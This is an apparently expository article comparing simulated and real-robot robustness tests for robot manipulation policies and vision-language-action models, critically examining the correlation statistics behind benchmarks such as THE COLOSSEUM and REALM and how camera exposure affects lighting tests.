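SIMPLER's factor comparison used real-robot results from another group's experiments, whereas Pumacay, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran both the simulated and real tests for *THE COLOSSEUM* themselves. They built a simulated robustness suite, 3D-printed the objects from four of its tasks, and repeated the changes on a physical arm. They report that the simulated and real results are correlated, with an R² of 0.614. That figure measures how closely the two sets of results agree across tasks under each change. It can't show whether the changes rank in the same order in simulation and on the robot, and the paper's evidence on that ranking covers only some of the factors.

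### The simulated suite

THE COLOSSEUM extends RLBench, a collection of 100 simulated tasks for a tabletop robot arm that includes scripts for generating demonstrations automatically. Pumacay and colleagues chose 20 of the tasks. The shortest, such as opening a drawer, take fewer than 100 control steps, while emptying a dishwasher can take more than 1,000.

The online Colosseum documentation lists twelve factors. Six are the colour, texture and size of the object the robot handles (such as a wine bottle) and of the "receiver" object it doesn't handle directly (such as a wine rack). The other six are light colour, table colour, table texture, wall texture, distractor objects and camera pose.

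Pumacay and colleagues count fourteen factors in the published conference abstract because the final version adds two physical properties of the objects, friction and mass. These two add little to the comparison with real-robot tests. The detailed results for PerAct, the policy the team later ran on the robot, cover them on only four tasks, and PerAct fails two of those every time, even in the base condition. The real-robot tests in the preprint use the original twelve factors.

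Each policy trained on 100 demonstrations per task with none of the twelve changes, then made 25 attempts for each pair of task and factor. Two policies, R3M-MLP and MVP-MLP, work from ordinary camera images. The other two, PerAct and RVT, use depth cameras to build a three-dimensional picture of the scene. According to the abstract, single factors cut success by 30–50%, all of them together cut it by at least 75%, and the most harmful were distractors, the colour of the target object and lighting.

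These drops are relative to base success rates that differ widely. In the detailed results, PerAct's base success rate averages 34.5% over the 20 tasks, while the two image-based policies each average only about 3% and fail every base rollout on 15 tasks. For them, a 50% drop is a loss of one or two percentage points, which is too little to rank twelve factors with any confidence.

Where camera pose ranks among harmful changes depends on the policy's design. It was the most harmful change for RT-1 in Xie and colleagues' tests, and it is among the most harmful for the image-based policies in THE COLOSSEUM. But PerAct's average success rate rose slightly when the cameras moved, from 34.5% to 36.3%. PerAct converts its depth images into a 100 × 100 × 100 grid of small cubes covering a cubic metre. If the software has the cameras' positions and orientations, the same table produces nearly the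 same grid from any angle.

### A copy with printed objects

For the real-world tests, Pumacay and colleagues copied four of the simulated tasks: sliding a block onto a target, putting a square piece on a peg, scooping up a cube with a spatula, and returning a misplaced chess piece to its square. They used a Franka Panda arm, which is also the model in RLBench, and a single depth camera on a tripod.

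| Change | In simulation | On the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Object colour | One of 20 colours | Red or blue plastic |
| Object texture | One of 213 textures | Two printed alternatives |
| Object size | Random, within a range set for each task | 20% smaller or larger |
| Light colour | Random dim colour on three lights | One colour-changing spotlight |
| Table and background | Random colours and textures | Two sets of table mats or wallpaper |
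| Distractors | Random choice from 78 object models | Extra objects on the table |
| Camera pose | Small random shifts and turns of three cameras | One camera, moved to two new places |

The simulated and real changes match more closely in kind than in strength. In the peg task, for example, the simulated piece is only made larger, by up to 50%, while the printed ones are 20% smaller or larger than the original. The team also recalibrated the camera after moving it, so the policy's software knew the new position. This tests a new but known viewpoint, which is much easier for PerAct than an unnoticed shift in the camera's position.

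The robot and the simulator ran separately trained policies. The team trained one PerAct model on five human demonstrations per real task and another on simulated versions of the same four tasks. The real-robot model trained for 200,000 steps on one example at a time and the simulation model for 50,000 steps on four at a time, so both processed the same number of examples. Unlike with SIMPLER, agreement here would therefore mean that the PerAct design leads to similar weaknesses in simulation and on the real robot. A developer couldn't use it to predict how a particular trained policy will behave on the robot.

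Each model made 10 attempts per test set in each of three separate runs. Some changes don't apply to every task, according to the suite's list, which leaves 45 combinations of task and condition. That makes about 1,350 rollouts in each domain, which is a lot for this field.

Pumacay and colleagues report that they could not precisely reproduce object positions, orientations or the execution of each task, in either the training data or the tests, and that they could test only two settings per factor. They therefore describe the real-world findings as mainly a comparison between two distributions of performance.

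### What the R² values compare

Pumacay and colleagues compute R² separately for each factor. For table colour, for example, they take the success rate of each task in each run with the table colour changed. They plot each simulated success rate against a real one for the same task and fit a straight line through the points. R² is the share of the variation that the line explains. The abstract prints 0.614 with a bar over the R, the usual sign for a mean, so it is presumably the average over factors.

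Neither the base condition nor any other factor enters this calculation. It asks whether the tasks that are hard with a new table colour in simulation are also hard with a new table colour on the robot, which is task agreement within a single factor. An invented example shows how little that can reveal about the factors. Suppose four tasks have the same base success rates in simulation and on the robot, and then lighting and camera changes produce these results, in percent:

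| Condition | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New lighting, simulated | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| New lighting, real | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 35 |
| New camera pose, simulated | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 35 |
| New camera pose, real | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 50 |

Within each factor, the points lie exactly on a line, so both R² values are 1. Yet changing the camera does more harm in simulation, and changing the lighting does more harm on the robot.

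The values that Pumacay and colleagues report vary a good deal.

| R² | Factors |
|---|---|
| 0.74 to 0.94 | Table colour (the highest), background texture, distractors, light colour, and the receiver object's colour, texture and size |
| 0.46 to 0.52 | Handled object's colour, table texture, camera pose |
| Not given in the text | Handled object's texture and size |

If 0.614 is the plain mean of all twelve values, the two missing ones, for object texture and object size, can average at most about 0.3. That maximum assumes the other ten are as low as their ranges allow.

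Some of the high values are based on very few tasks. Only the peg and spatula tasks cover receiver texture and receiver size, because the sliding task has no receiver object and the suite can't change the chessboard's texture or size. A line always fits two tasks' average results perfectly, so only scatter between runs can keep R² below 1. R² will be high whenever the two tasks clearly differ in difficulty in both domains, even if the easier task in simulation is the harder one on the robot, because R² doesn't show whether the correlation is positive or negative.

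Four tasks are also a small sample. For four unrelated pairs of normally distributed numbers, Pearson r is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so R² is 0.74 or more 14% of the time. Using all three runs gives twelve points, but these are repeats of the same four tasks, and the pairing of simulated runs with real ones is arbitrary.

R² can be low even when the simulated and real results agree. Changing the handled object's colour cut PerAct's success on the real robot by 82.6%, which must have left most tasks close to zero. When success rates barely differ between tasks, there is little variation for a line to explain. Object colour therefore gets only a moderate R², even though it is the factor that both sets of results most clearly show to be severely harmful.

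### Which changes did the most harm

Pumacay and colleagues show the real success rates in a chart and give exact changes for only two factors. New object colours reduced success by 82.6%, but new object sizes raised it by 4.34%. These figures are almost exactly 19/23 and 1/23, which suggests that both are relative changes from the same base rate. With 120 base rollouts (three runs of 10 on each of four tasks), the loss from new colours could be from 16 to 63 percentage points, depending on that base rate.

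The simulated side is easier to reconstruct because the appendix lists PerAct's success for every task and factor. The table below averages those results over the four copied tasks, leaving out a task wherever the change doesn't apply. The results come from the PerAct model trained on all 20 tasks, whereas the team compared a four-task model with the robot. The table therefore shows the suite's usual ranking of changes for these tasks, not the exact simulated results used in the comparison.

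| Factor | Tasks | Base success | Success after change | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object colour | 4 | 37% | 16% | 21 |
| Object texture | 3 | 48% | 28% | 20 |
| Table texture | 4 | 37% | 19% | 18 |
| Table colour | 4 | 37% | 23% | 14 |
| Camera pose | 4 | 37% | 29% | 8 |
| Light colour | 4 | 37% | 30% | 7 |
| Distractors | 4 | 37% | 32% | 5 |
| Receiver size | 2 | 40% | 36% | 4 |
| Object size | 4 | 37% | 35% | 2 |
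| Receiver texture | 2 | 40% | 44% | −4 |
| Background texture | 4 | 37% | 44% | −7 |
| Receiver colour | 3 | 41% | 49% | −8 |

The two factors with known real-robot results fit this ranking well. Object colour does the most harm in simulation and severe harm on the robot, while object size makes little difference on average in either. The top factors are too close to separate, though, because object colour and table texture differ by only three rollouts out of the 100 behind each four-task average.

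The small effect of object size also averages large effects in opposite directions. In simulation, resizing the block raised success in the sliding task from 24% to 68%, while resizing the chess pieces lowered success in the chess task from 44% to zero. The average therefore understates how much size matters in both tasks.

The abstract names distractors and lighting among the three most harmful factors, based on several policies over 20 tasks. For this policy on these four tasks, distractors rank only seventh and lighting sixth.

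Pumacay and colleagues also report the gaps between the success rates of the simulated and real models, which bear on factor agreement more directly than the R² values do. The gap was 6.67% in the base condition and under 5% for object texture, light colour, table colour, table texture and distractors. If those are percentage points, simulation came close to the real success rate under each of these changes. The drops from the base condition could still differ by almost 12 points where the base gap and the perturbed gap go in opposite directions, enough to move table colour from fourth place to about ninth in the table above. Pumacay and colleagues attribute the larger gaps for the remaining factors to how people marked the robot's target positions, the physical contact between robot and objects, and visual differences in the training data.

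*THE COLOSSEUM* concludes that at least seven of the twelve factors show a strong correlation between simulated and real results, and it tells entrants to its simulated competition to expect similar generalization in the real world. The results support a narrower claim, that PerAct models trained separately in simulation and on the robot have similar average success under several visual changes, and that a new object colour badly affects both. The published figures don't establish that the twelve factors rank in the same order in simulation and on the robot, and they come from a single policy design. Newer policies do far better on the suite. *BridgeVLA++* (2026) averages 65.2% over the twelve factors, RLBench's ordinary task variations and a test with every change at once, compared with PerAct's 34.5% with no changes.

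### Three everyday scenes

The preprint's appendix describes a smaller experiment on the sliding task. Pumacay and colleagues took three combinations of changes from the real-world tests and set up three corresponding scenes that were more natural (a workbench, a dining table and a table in a study). They ran the PerAct model trained on real demonstrations in both kinds of scene, with 10 episodes in each of five trials. Both sets of results therefore appear to come from the real robot. If so, the experiment tests whether laboratory perturbations resemble everyday conditions, without using simulation.

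THE COLOSSEUM reports a strong correlation for two of the three combinations. The appendix lists the success rate in every trial, so readers can recompute the figures.

| Changes | Mean success, laboratory | Mean success, natural scene | Printed correlation | Recomputed r | r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractors, object size | 24% | 12% | 0.75 | −0.87 | 0.75 |
| Distractors, light colour | 64% | 46% | 0.01 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
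| Light colour, table texture, distractors, object size | 36% | 20% | 0.83 | −0.91 | 0.83 |

The printed correlations are squared, so they don't show that the correlation is negative in all three cases. For the last combination, the success rates were 30, 40, 40, 40 and 30% in the laboratory trials and 30, 10, 10, 20 and 30% in the natural ones, so the higher laboratory scores are paired with the lower natural scores.

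The negative sign is not evidence against the benchmark, however, because the appendix gives no reason to pair the first laboratory trial with the first natural one. The trials are separate repeats under fixed conditions, listed in arbitrary order. Sorting both lists from lowest to highest changes r from −0.91 to +0.91 for the last combination and from −0.87 to +0.66 for the first, without changing any of the results. Because r depends on this arbitrary order, neither the printed "strong" correlations nor their negative versions are meaningful.

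The averages are more informative. The three combinations rank in the same order in the laboratory and in the natural scenes, and the natural scenes are harder by 12 to 18 points. Each average covers 50 rollouts, so the order is probably real, but two rankings of three items would match by chance one time in six.

The averages also complicate the finding that object size is harmless. In the laboratory, success was only 24% with distractors and a new object size, compared with 64% with distractors and new lighting. This suggests size matters a good deal for this task on the real robot, although the particular distractors may have differed too. In simulation, changing the object size helped more on this task than any other change.

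### The successor compares across factors

*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) fits a separate line for each task, plotting the task's simulated success rate against its real one under each change. The points on each line are therefore factors instead of tasks, which is much closer to a test of factor agreement.

The new suite has 28 tasks and 19 perturbations, and its faster simulator makes 200 rollouts per combination practical. For the real tests, Morgan and colleagues trained ACT, the imitation-learning policy that also appeared in *FabricBench*, on 60 demonstrations for each of three tasks: lifting a cube, rotating an arrow and standing a peg upright. They then changed the handled object's size and colour, the background colour, the light colour and the distractors.

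Averaged over the three tasks, R² was 0.798 and the Spearman correlation was 0.916. Simulation did not reliably predict the absolute success rates. But because the relation was nearly linear within a task, Morgan and colleagues argue that a team could measure the real success rate in the base condition and under one change, then estimate the rest from simulation. That would save a lot of robot time if the relation held for other policies and tasks.

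The Spearman correlation probably overstates the agreement on factors somewhat. Morgan and colleagues' plot includes the base condition among its points. If the correlation also includes it, and it ranks first in both domains, even a random ordering of the five changes would give a correlation of 0.43 on average. An average of 0.916 is still well above that.

The choice of changes is a more serious limitation. The real tests leave out camera pose and table texture, the two factors that most harmed RT-1 on the real robot in Xie and colleagues' study. They also leave out π0.5, the benchmark's VLA. In the simulated single-arm tasks, visual changes cut success by an average of 28.6% for ACT but only 7.7% for π0.5, so a close match between simulation and reality for ACT may not extend to π0.5.

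## REALM: paired tests of vision-language-action models under five changes

The real-robot factor tests described so far used RT-1, PerAct and ACT, none of which is a VLA. Sedlacek and colleagues tested three VLAs under five matching changes, both in REALM, their simulated benchmark, and on a physical robot. They found that simulated scores track real ones closely across policies and tasks. This doesn't establish whether the five changes rank in the same order in both settings, but in 2026 another group compared a coarser ranking in REALM and on a real robot and found the same order.

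### A simulated DROID robot

REALM simulates DROID, a standard robot setup built around a seven-joint Franka Panda arm. Many laboratories have recorded demonstrations with it in varied surroundings, and developers have released VLAs trained on these recordings. The same trained network can therefore run in the simulator and on the robot, as with SIMPLER, whereas THE COLOSSEUM needed a separate model for each. REALM covers seven skills, including picking, stacking and rotating, and has 15 perturbations and more than 3,500 objects.

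For the paired tests, Sedlacek and colleagues built a "digital cousin" of a real scene that the policies had not seen in training. The cousin has similar objects in a similar arrangement. It is easier to build than a digital twin, which copies the scene exactly, but the differences in appearance may make a change harsher in simulation than in the real world, or the reverse.

REALM also had to make the simulated arm move like the real one. The same commands can produce different movements if the joints have different friction or inertia, so REALM fitted 14 friction and armature parameters, presumably two for each of the seven joints, to recorded movements of a real arm. Armature is extra inertia that a simulator adds to a joint to represent the turning parts of its motor. SIMPLER tuned stiffness and damping instead. Errors in the fitted parameters affect every condition, including the base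 condition, so they partly cancel when one calculates a drop in performance. These errors matter most for changes that require different movements, such as a heavier object or one near the edge of the arm's reach.

Sedlacek and colleagues compared the policy's attention maps, which show how much weight a network gives to each part of an image, for simulated and real images. The maps had a similarity of 0.85, where 1 means identical. This is some evidence that the policy doesn't attend to entirely the wrong places in simulated images. But two maps can be similar overall and still differ on the few pixels around the gripper that decide whether a grasp succeeds, and a policy can attend to the right object and still move badly. The figure also needs a baseline, such as the similarity between maps for two unrelated real scenes, which could be high if the network always gives much of its attention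 to the same parts of the image. For ranking the factors, it matters whether the similarity stays about the same under each perturbation. If it falls sharply only under new lighting, the simulated lighting test is suspect even if the average similarity is high.

### Credit for partial progress

REALM scores each rollout by task progression, a number from 0 to 1 that rises as the policy completes stages of the task. Suppose putting a cube into a bowl has five equal stages: reach the cube, grasp it, lift it, carry it to the bowl and release it. A policy that lifts the cube and then drops it scores 0.6, although it would fail a pass-or-fail test.

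Task progression helps with policies that rarely finish a task. If one change makes the policy miss the bowl every time and another stops it from ever reaching the cube, the success rate is zero under both. Task progression is 0.8 under the first and 0 under the second, so it shows which change does more damage.

However, a ranking based on progression depends on how the task is divided into stages. A policy loses more points when a change interferes early, for example by hiding the target, than when it spoils the final release, and splitting the approach into three stages would widen the gap. Rankings based on progression and on success can therefore differ even when they come from the same rollouts. A user who only cares whether the cube ends up in the bowl may reasonably prefer the success rate.

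### What nearly 800 paired rollouts establish

REALM's validation used nearly 800 paired rollouts, covering three VLAs (π0, π0-FAST and GR00T N1.5), seven tasks and five visual and behavioural perturbations. If every model was tested on every task under the base condition and each perturbation, there were about six paired rollouts for each of the 126 combinations. REALM reports high correlations between simulated and real results, both overall and within each perturbation.

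Within one perturbation, each point on the plot is one policy on one task. A high correlation means that the policy-task pairs that score well in simulation under new lighting, for example, also score well on the robot under new lighting. THE COLOSSEUM measured the same kind of agreement, but REALM's points also cover several policies.

In REALM too, the correlation and MMRV under each perturbation can't show how the perturbations rank by the damage they do. If new lighting lowered every real score by a further 0.2, both measures would stay the same under new lighting, but lighting could go from the least damaging perturbation in the real tests to the most damaging.

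The overall correlation does react to such a shift, but weakly. Suppose that differences between the perturbations' average scores make up a share w of the total variance, both in simulation and on the robot, and that every perturbation has the same number of results. Then

r overall = (1 − w) × r within + w × r between.

Here "r within" is the correlation after subtracting each perturbation's average from its results, and "r between" is the correlation of those averages. In an invented but plausible case, the averages have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the results within a perturbation have one of 0.25, so w is about 0.04. If r within is 0.9, the overall correlation is 0.90 when the averages agree perfectly and 0.82 when they are perfectly reversed. Most readers would accept either value as a successful validation.

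Directly testing whether simulation and the real robot agree on which changes harm a policy most takes only ten numbers, the average drop in performance for each of the five perturbations in each setting. REALM's validation doesn't rank the perturbations by their average drop on the real robot.

### Fifteen changes ranked in simulation

They do rank all 15 perturbations in simulation. Each VLA made 25 attempts at each of ten tasks, in the base condition and under every perturbation, which comes to 4,000 rollouts per policy. The effect of perturbation p is the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) from the base condition:

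RMSD(p) = √[ (1/MT) Σₘ Σₜ ( s(m, t, p) − s(m, t, base) )² ],

where s(m, t, p) is the average task progression of policy m on task t under p, M is 3 and T is 10. In other words, one takes the change in progression for each of the 30 pairs of policy and task, squares it, averages the squares and takes the root. The published order uses a version normalized for each policy, so it need not match the order of the raw values exactly.

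| Rank | Change | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unseen object to handle | Behavioural |
| 2 | Pose of the handled object | Behavioural |
| 3 | Distractors | Visual |
| 4 | Instruction that needs general knowledge | Semantic |
| 5 | Instruction that refers to an object's use | Semantic |
| 6 | Shape of the handled object | Behavioural |
| 7 | Switch to another familiar object in the scene | Behavioural |
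| 8 | Camera viewpoint | Visual |
| 9 | Different skill, same object | Behavioural |
| 10 and 13 | Reworded instruction; object described by its properties | Semantic |
| 11 | Mass of the handled object | Behavioural |
| 12 | Instruction that refers to spatial relations | Semantic |
| 14 | Lighting | Visual |
| 15 | Blur and contrast | Visual |

Only five of these 15 changes, all visual or behavioural, had a matching test on the robot. The other ten are ranked on simulation results alone. They include all five semantic changes, two of which are in the top five.

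Lighting and image quality rank last. Sedlacek and colleagues suggest this is because the DROID recordings cover such varied visual conditions and the VLAs started from models pretrained on internet images. Viewpoint ranks only eighth, although it was the worst change for RT-1 on the real robot. The training data may explain much of this difference, since DROID also has unusually varied viewpoints, whereas RT-1's demonstrations all had the same head angle.

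Like the mean absolute change, RMSD doesn't show whether a change helps or hurts. Its square is the squared average change plus the variance of the changes across policies and tasks, so uneven effects raise RMSD even if they average to zero. Some viewpoint changes improved the absolute progression of both π0 and π0-FAST, so viewpoint's eighth place may overstate how much it hurts performance. Object pose's second place is easier to interpret because progression fell by an average of 0.12 for both policies.

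Chance also raises every RMSD. Even if a perturbation has no effect, two averages of 25 rollouts will differ a little, and squaring makes every difference positive. If single-rollout scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, which is plausible for scores between 0 and 1, a perturbation with no effect has an expected RMSD of about 0.4 × √(2/25) = 0.11. Sedlacek and colleagues take RMSDs of at least 0.12 for all four purely visual changes as a sign of consistent sensitivity, but the true effect of a change with an RMSD near 0.12 could be as small as 0.04. The reported order of lighting and blur may mean very little, though their position at the bottom of the ranking is believable.

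The ranking also averages over policies with different weaknesses. Semantic changes hurt π0 much more than π0-FAST, and Sedlacek and colleagues say that π0 accounts for much of the high RMSD for these changes. They suspect that π0's diffusion training, which teaches the network to produce movements by removing noise, harms its understanding of language. For π0-FAST alone, semantic changes might therefore rank well below fourth and fifth place.

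GR00T N1.5's progression was so low even in the base condition that most changes could barely reduce it, and Sedlacek and colleagues discuss only the two π policies when they interpret individual changes. Yet the RMSD formula still includes GR00T. Its scores vary between conditions partly by chance, and normalizing by policy could give that noise more weight. If its scores were constant, including it would shrink every RMSD by the same 18% and leave the order of the raw values unchanged. In the validation, a weak policy tends to raise the correlation, because its low scores in both simulated and real tests widen the range of the data. To limit such floor effects, the team kept the base tasks close to the DROID training data.

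### The same order on another group's robot

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* ranks four groups of changes by how much they harm a policy, both on a real DROID robot and in simulation (REALM, VLA-Arena and SIMPLER). It tested five policies: π0, π0-FAST, π0.5, GR00T N1.6 and GR00T N1.7. The scores below are the paper's normalized sensitivities, averaged over the five policies, where 0 is a policy's least harmful group and 1 its most harmful.

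| Group | Real robot | REALM | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (unseen objects) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.297 | – |
| Layout (object positions) | 0.679 | 0.644 | 1.000 | 0.670 |
| Language (changed instructions) | 0.241 | 0.473 | 0.031 | 0.340 |
| Vision (lighting, blur, contrast) | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.540 |

REALM ranks the four groups in the same order as the real robot, which would happen by chance one time in 24. VLA-Arena swaps first with second and third with fourth, giving a Spearman correlation of 0.6 with the real-robot order. SIMPLER has no unseen-object test, and it ranks vision above language.

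The order also fits Sedlacek and colleagues' simulated ranking. The four groups correspond roughly to unseen objects (ranked first), object pose (second), reworded instructions (tenth or thirteenth), and lighting with blur and contrast (last two). Real-robot tests by different experimenters, mostly on newer policies, now support both ends of that ranking. This evidence doesn't extend to distractors, viewpoint, mass or shape, which have no group of their own.

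*A Practical Recipe* modifies REALM's layout test. According to the paper, the original test changed only the objects around the handled object, so a policy could succeed by repeating a memorized movement. The revised test therefore moves the handled object as well. This makes it more like REALM's separate object-pose perturbation than like the distractor test.

Unseen objects are the least closely matched group across the simulators. The team used similar changes of wording, layout and appearance in each simulator but kept each one's default set of unseen objects, because shapes and grasping points are hard to match. The group's apparent harm must depend on which objects are in the set, which could partly explain why VLA-Arena ranks it so much lower than REALM does.

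Simulated and real tests agreed less on the order of the policies than on the order of the groups of changes. REALM's average Spearman correlation for the order of the five policies was 0.70, compared with 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.40 for SIMPLER. REALM's correlation was 0.9 under layout changes but only 0.6 under vision or language changes. A team using REALM here would have ranked the weaknesses correctly and the policies partly incorrectly, whereas the usual worry is that simulation will rank the policies correctly and the weaknesses incorrectly.

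### How much of the 0.924 comes from the scale

*A Practical Recipe* also compares all 20 sensitivity scores (five policies times four groups) without averaging them first. For REALM, the Spearman correlation is 0.924, the Pearson correlation is 0.875 and the mean absolute error is 0.110. The scale makes these figures look better than they should because it always assigns 0 to one group and 1 to another for each policy.

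In the table, behaviour averages exactly 1 both in REALM and on the robot, so it was the most harmful group for all five policies in both. Vision was the least harmful for all five in REALM, and its average of 0.008 on the robot means it was the least harmful, or extremely close to it, for all five there too. Ten of the 20 scores therefore match almost perfectly. Nearly all the error comes from the ten scores for layout and language, where it averages about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. REALM overstates the average sensitivity to language by 0.23.

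The Spearman correlation has the same problem. If the ten extreme scores matched perfectly and the ten middle scores were uncorrelated, the correlation would still average 0.87. Matching the extremes is useful, since it means that REALM identifies each policy's worst group. But the correlation of 0.924 is only weak evidence that REALM can measure how one policy's response to layout or language differs from another's.

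The normalized scores don't show the size of the harm, so lighting could still have hurt performance on the robot even though the vision group scored near 0. The group also combines lighting with blur and contrast, so a severe effect of one could be masked by mild effects of the others.

### Tuning the policy to the simulator

A VLA may fail in simulation because the pictures look unfamiliar. *A Practical Recipe* therefore trained the policies briefly on simulated demonstrations before testing them in REALM. This raised the Pearson correlation of the sensitivity scores from 0.875 to 0.970 and cut the error from 0.110 to 0.041. The average rank correlation for policies rose from 0.70 to 0.875. Although the simulated results became a better guide to the real ones, some policies became worse at some tasks, such as stacking a cube.

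However, the tuned policies probably had no real tests of their own. One full set of tests, with five policies, nine tasks, five conditions (including the base condition) and five repeats, takes 1,125 real rollouts. REALM reports 1,115 in total, too few for a second set. If the tuned policies were not tested on real robots, the improvement comes from comparing their simulated results with real results from a different version of those policies.

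The right amount of tuning is also hard to know in advance. Five demonstrations per task improved several measures and ten gave the best agreement, but twenty made agreement on the factors worse than no tuning. The team needed the real results to identify ten as the best choice, so a developer who uses simulation to avoid real tests would have to guess.

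## Room light and image brightness: a real-robot lighting test

Lighting was the second least harmful of REALM's 15 simulated changes, yet the abstract of THE COLOSSEUM lists it among the three most harmful. The two suites used different policies and amounts of change, but the camera may also matter. Most cameras adjust to the light, so dimming a room and darkening an image are different tests, even if both are called "lighting". Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance*, measured how different they can be.

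### Eighty rollouts at two light levels

Cowling used an SO-101, a low-cost robot arm, with one USB camera in front of it and another on its wrist. The robot had 30 seconds to put a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red ones. Cowling trained four policies on the same 50 demonstrations, recorded at about 500 lux (a measure of the light falling on a surface). Two were the imitation-learning methods ACT and Diffusion Policy, and two were VLAs, π0.5 and the much smaller SmolVLA. Each policy made ten rollouts at an average of 519 lux. The next day it made ten more at 45 lux, with the ball in the same ten places.

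| Policy | Normal light | Low light | Change (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 5/10 | 4/10 | −10 | −45 to +29 |
| SmolVLA | 2/10 | 1/10 | −10 | −42 to +24 |
| Diffusion Policy | 6/10 | 7/10 | +10 | −28 to +45 |
| π0.5 | 7/10 | 7/10 | 0 | −36 to +36 |
| All four | 20/40 | 19/40 | −2.5 | −23 to +19 |

An 11.5-fold drop in room light therefore led to one fewer success in 40 rollouts. The individual rows are weak evidence, because with ten rollouts per condition, a true fall in success rate from 70% to 40% would reach statistical significance only 12% of the time. The pooled result is more useful. Cowling puts the probability of an average drop of 20 percentage points or more at 2.4%, and of 10 points or more at 19%.

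The design has other weaknesses. The two light levels were tested on different days, and one person, who knew the condition, placed the ball and scored every rollout. There was only one task, and SmolVLA succeeded so rarely that its success rate had little room to fall. Cowling also ran the low-light Diffusion Policy block twice by mistake, ten minutes apart. Both runs had seven successes, but their outcomes matched at only six of the ten ball positions, about as many as expected by chance.

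Other groups have found larger losses. In *ForeTac-VLA* (2026), low light reduced the average success of three policies by 15 to 18.75 points over four real tasks. The tasks and policies differ from Cowling's, and the images that reached the policies may have differed too.

### From the room to the image

Cowling measured the light at each camera and then the brightness of every recorded frame.

| Measure | Front camera | Wrist camera |
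|---|---|---|
| Fall in light at the camera | 10.7-fold | 10.2-fold |
| Mean brightness in training (0–255) | 157.7 | 163.3 |
| Mean brightness, normal light | 161.3 | 161.6 |
| Mean brightness, low light | 155.9 | 130.4 |

The front camera's images were only 3% darker in low light, and the wrist camera's were 19% darker. Automatic exposure probably limited the darkening. A photograph's brightness depends on how long the shutter stays open, how wide the lens opening is and how strongly the camera amplifies the sensor's signal (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024, *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*). Automatic exposure changes some of these settings to keep the image at a suitable brightness, and automatic white balance does something similar for colour. Cowling checked both cameras after the rollouts and found both features switched on.

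The percentages slightly understate how much darkening remained, because pixel values are not proportional to light. Cameras usually store roughly the 1/2.2 power of the light they receive, so

remaining share of light = (low-light brightness / normal brightness)^2.2.

This gives 93% for the front camera and 62% for the wrist camera. Without compensation, the shares would have been about 9% and 10%, and the front camera's mean brightness would have fallen from 161 to about 55. The policies therefore never received images nearly as dark as those an elevenfold drop in light would produce at a fixed exposure, so their steady success is not evidence that they can tolerate dark images. Cowling states this and notes that the role of automatic exposure is an inference, since no run had the exposure locked.

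A simulator leaves out the camera's adjustment if it darkens the finished image, or if it dims its virtual lamps but keeps its virtual camera's exposure fixed. If lighting ranked as very harmful in such a simulator and harmless on Cowling's robot, both results could be correct for the change tested. However, changing simulated lamps doesn't always have a large effect. In *RoboLab* (2026), success stayed between 90% and 100% when the light intensity changed 500-fold. The renderer may have compressed the change in brightness, or other lights may have kept the scene visible.

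The cameras also changed the base condition. Cowling had matched the normal light to the training recordings in lux, but the front camera's images were warmer and 47% more saturated than in training. In low light, their saturation was within 7% of the training value. The low-light condition was therefore closer in colour to the training data than the base condition was. As with SIMPLER's rendered base scenes, a drop measured from such a base could even be negative.

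### What happens when the exposure is fixed

In *E-VLA*, Zhai, Shi and colleagues (2026) come closest to providing the missing control. They used an SO100, a close relative of Cowling's arm, with one wrist camera whose gain and 10-millisecond exposure stayed fixed. They trained SmolVLA on demonstrations recorded at 200 lux and tested it on picking up an object and placing it in a cup, with partial credit for the pick. The score was 100% at 100 lux, 65% at 75 lux, 30% at 40 lux and zero at 30 lux. The fivefold drop in light from 200 to 40 lux therefore hurt performance far more than Cowling's elevenfold drop did.

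Training on darker scenes, down to 40 lux, raised SmolVLA's score at 40 lux to 80%, but it still scored zero at 25 lux. With π0.5 as the policy, the score was 87.5% at 40 lux and 10% at 25 lux. These thresholds are specific to one camera, whose images were already dark at 200 lux, with an average brightness of about 60 out of 255. So 40 lux in this experiment is not the same condition as 45 lux in Cowling's.

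In *RawVLA*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran π0.5 on four real two-armed tasks. They kept the policy and the room the same and changed only how software turned the sensor's raw data into an image.

| Image processing | Normal light | Low light |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 76.5% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 75.0% | 66.5% |

In low light, performance dropped by 76.5 points in one row and 8.5 in the other, which shows that image processing alone can determine whether lighting looks like a severe weakness or a mild one. It doesn't prove that ordinary automatic exposure protected Cowling's policies, because Liu and colleagues' adaptive processor is much more elaborate than a webcam's automatic exposure. It merges six frames to reduce noise, and they trained it to help the policy choose the right actions.

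Compensating for dim light can degrade the image in other ways. A longer exposure blurs anything that moves. When Zhai and colleagues lengthened the exposure from 100 to 300 milliseconds and adjusted the light along with it, SmolVLA's score fell from 100% to 40%. Cowling found no sign of extra blur. A camera can instead amplify the signal, but this also amplifies the noise, which Cowling couldn't assess because video compression had removed most of it from the recordings.

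Liu and colleagues showed in simulation how much the noise can matter. They ran π0.5 on LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks where it normally succeeds 97% of the time. In one test they darkened the image. In another they added the noise a sensor would produce in weaker light, then restored the brightness, roughly as automatic gain would.

| Reduction in light | Success, image darkened | Success, noise added and brightness restored |
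|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 96% | 97% |
| 16-fold | 96% | 83% |
| 32-fold | 86% | 10% |
| 64-fold | 32% | 0% |

At a 32-fold reduction, the drop is 11 points in the first test and 87 in the second. A benchmark could call either test "low light", and the choice between them could move lighting from near the bottom of a sensitivity ranking to the top. The thresholds depend on the simulated sensor, so they can't be used to predict how π0.5 would do with another camera.

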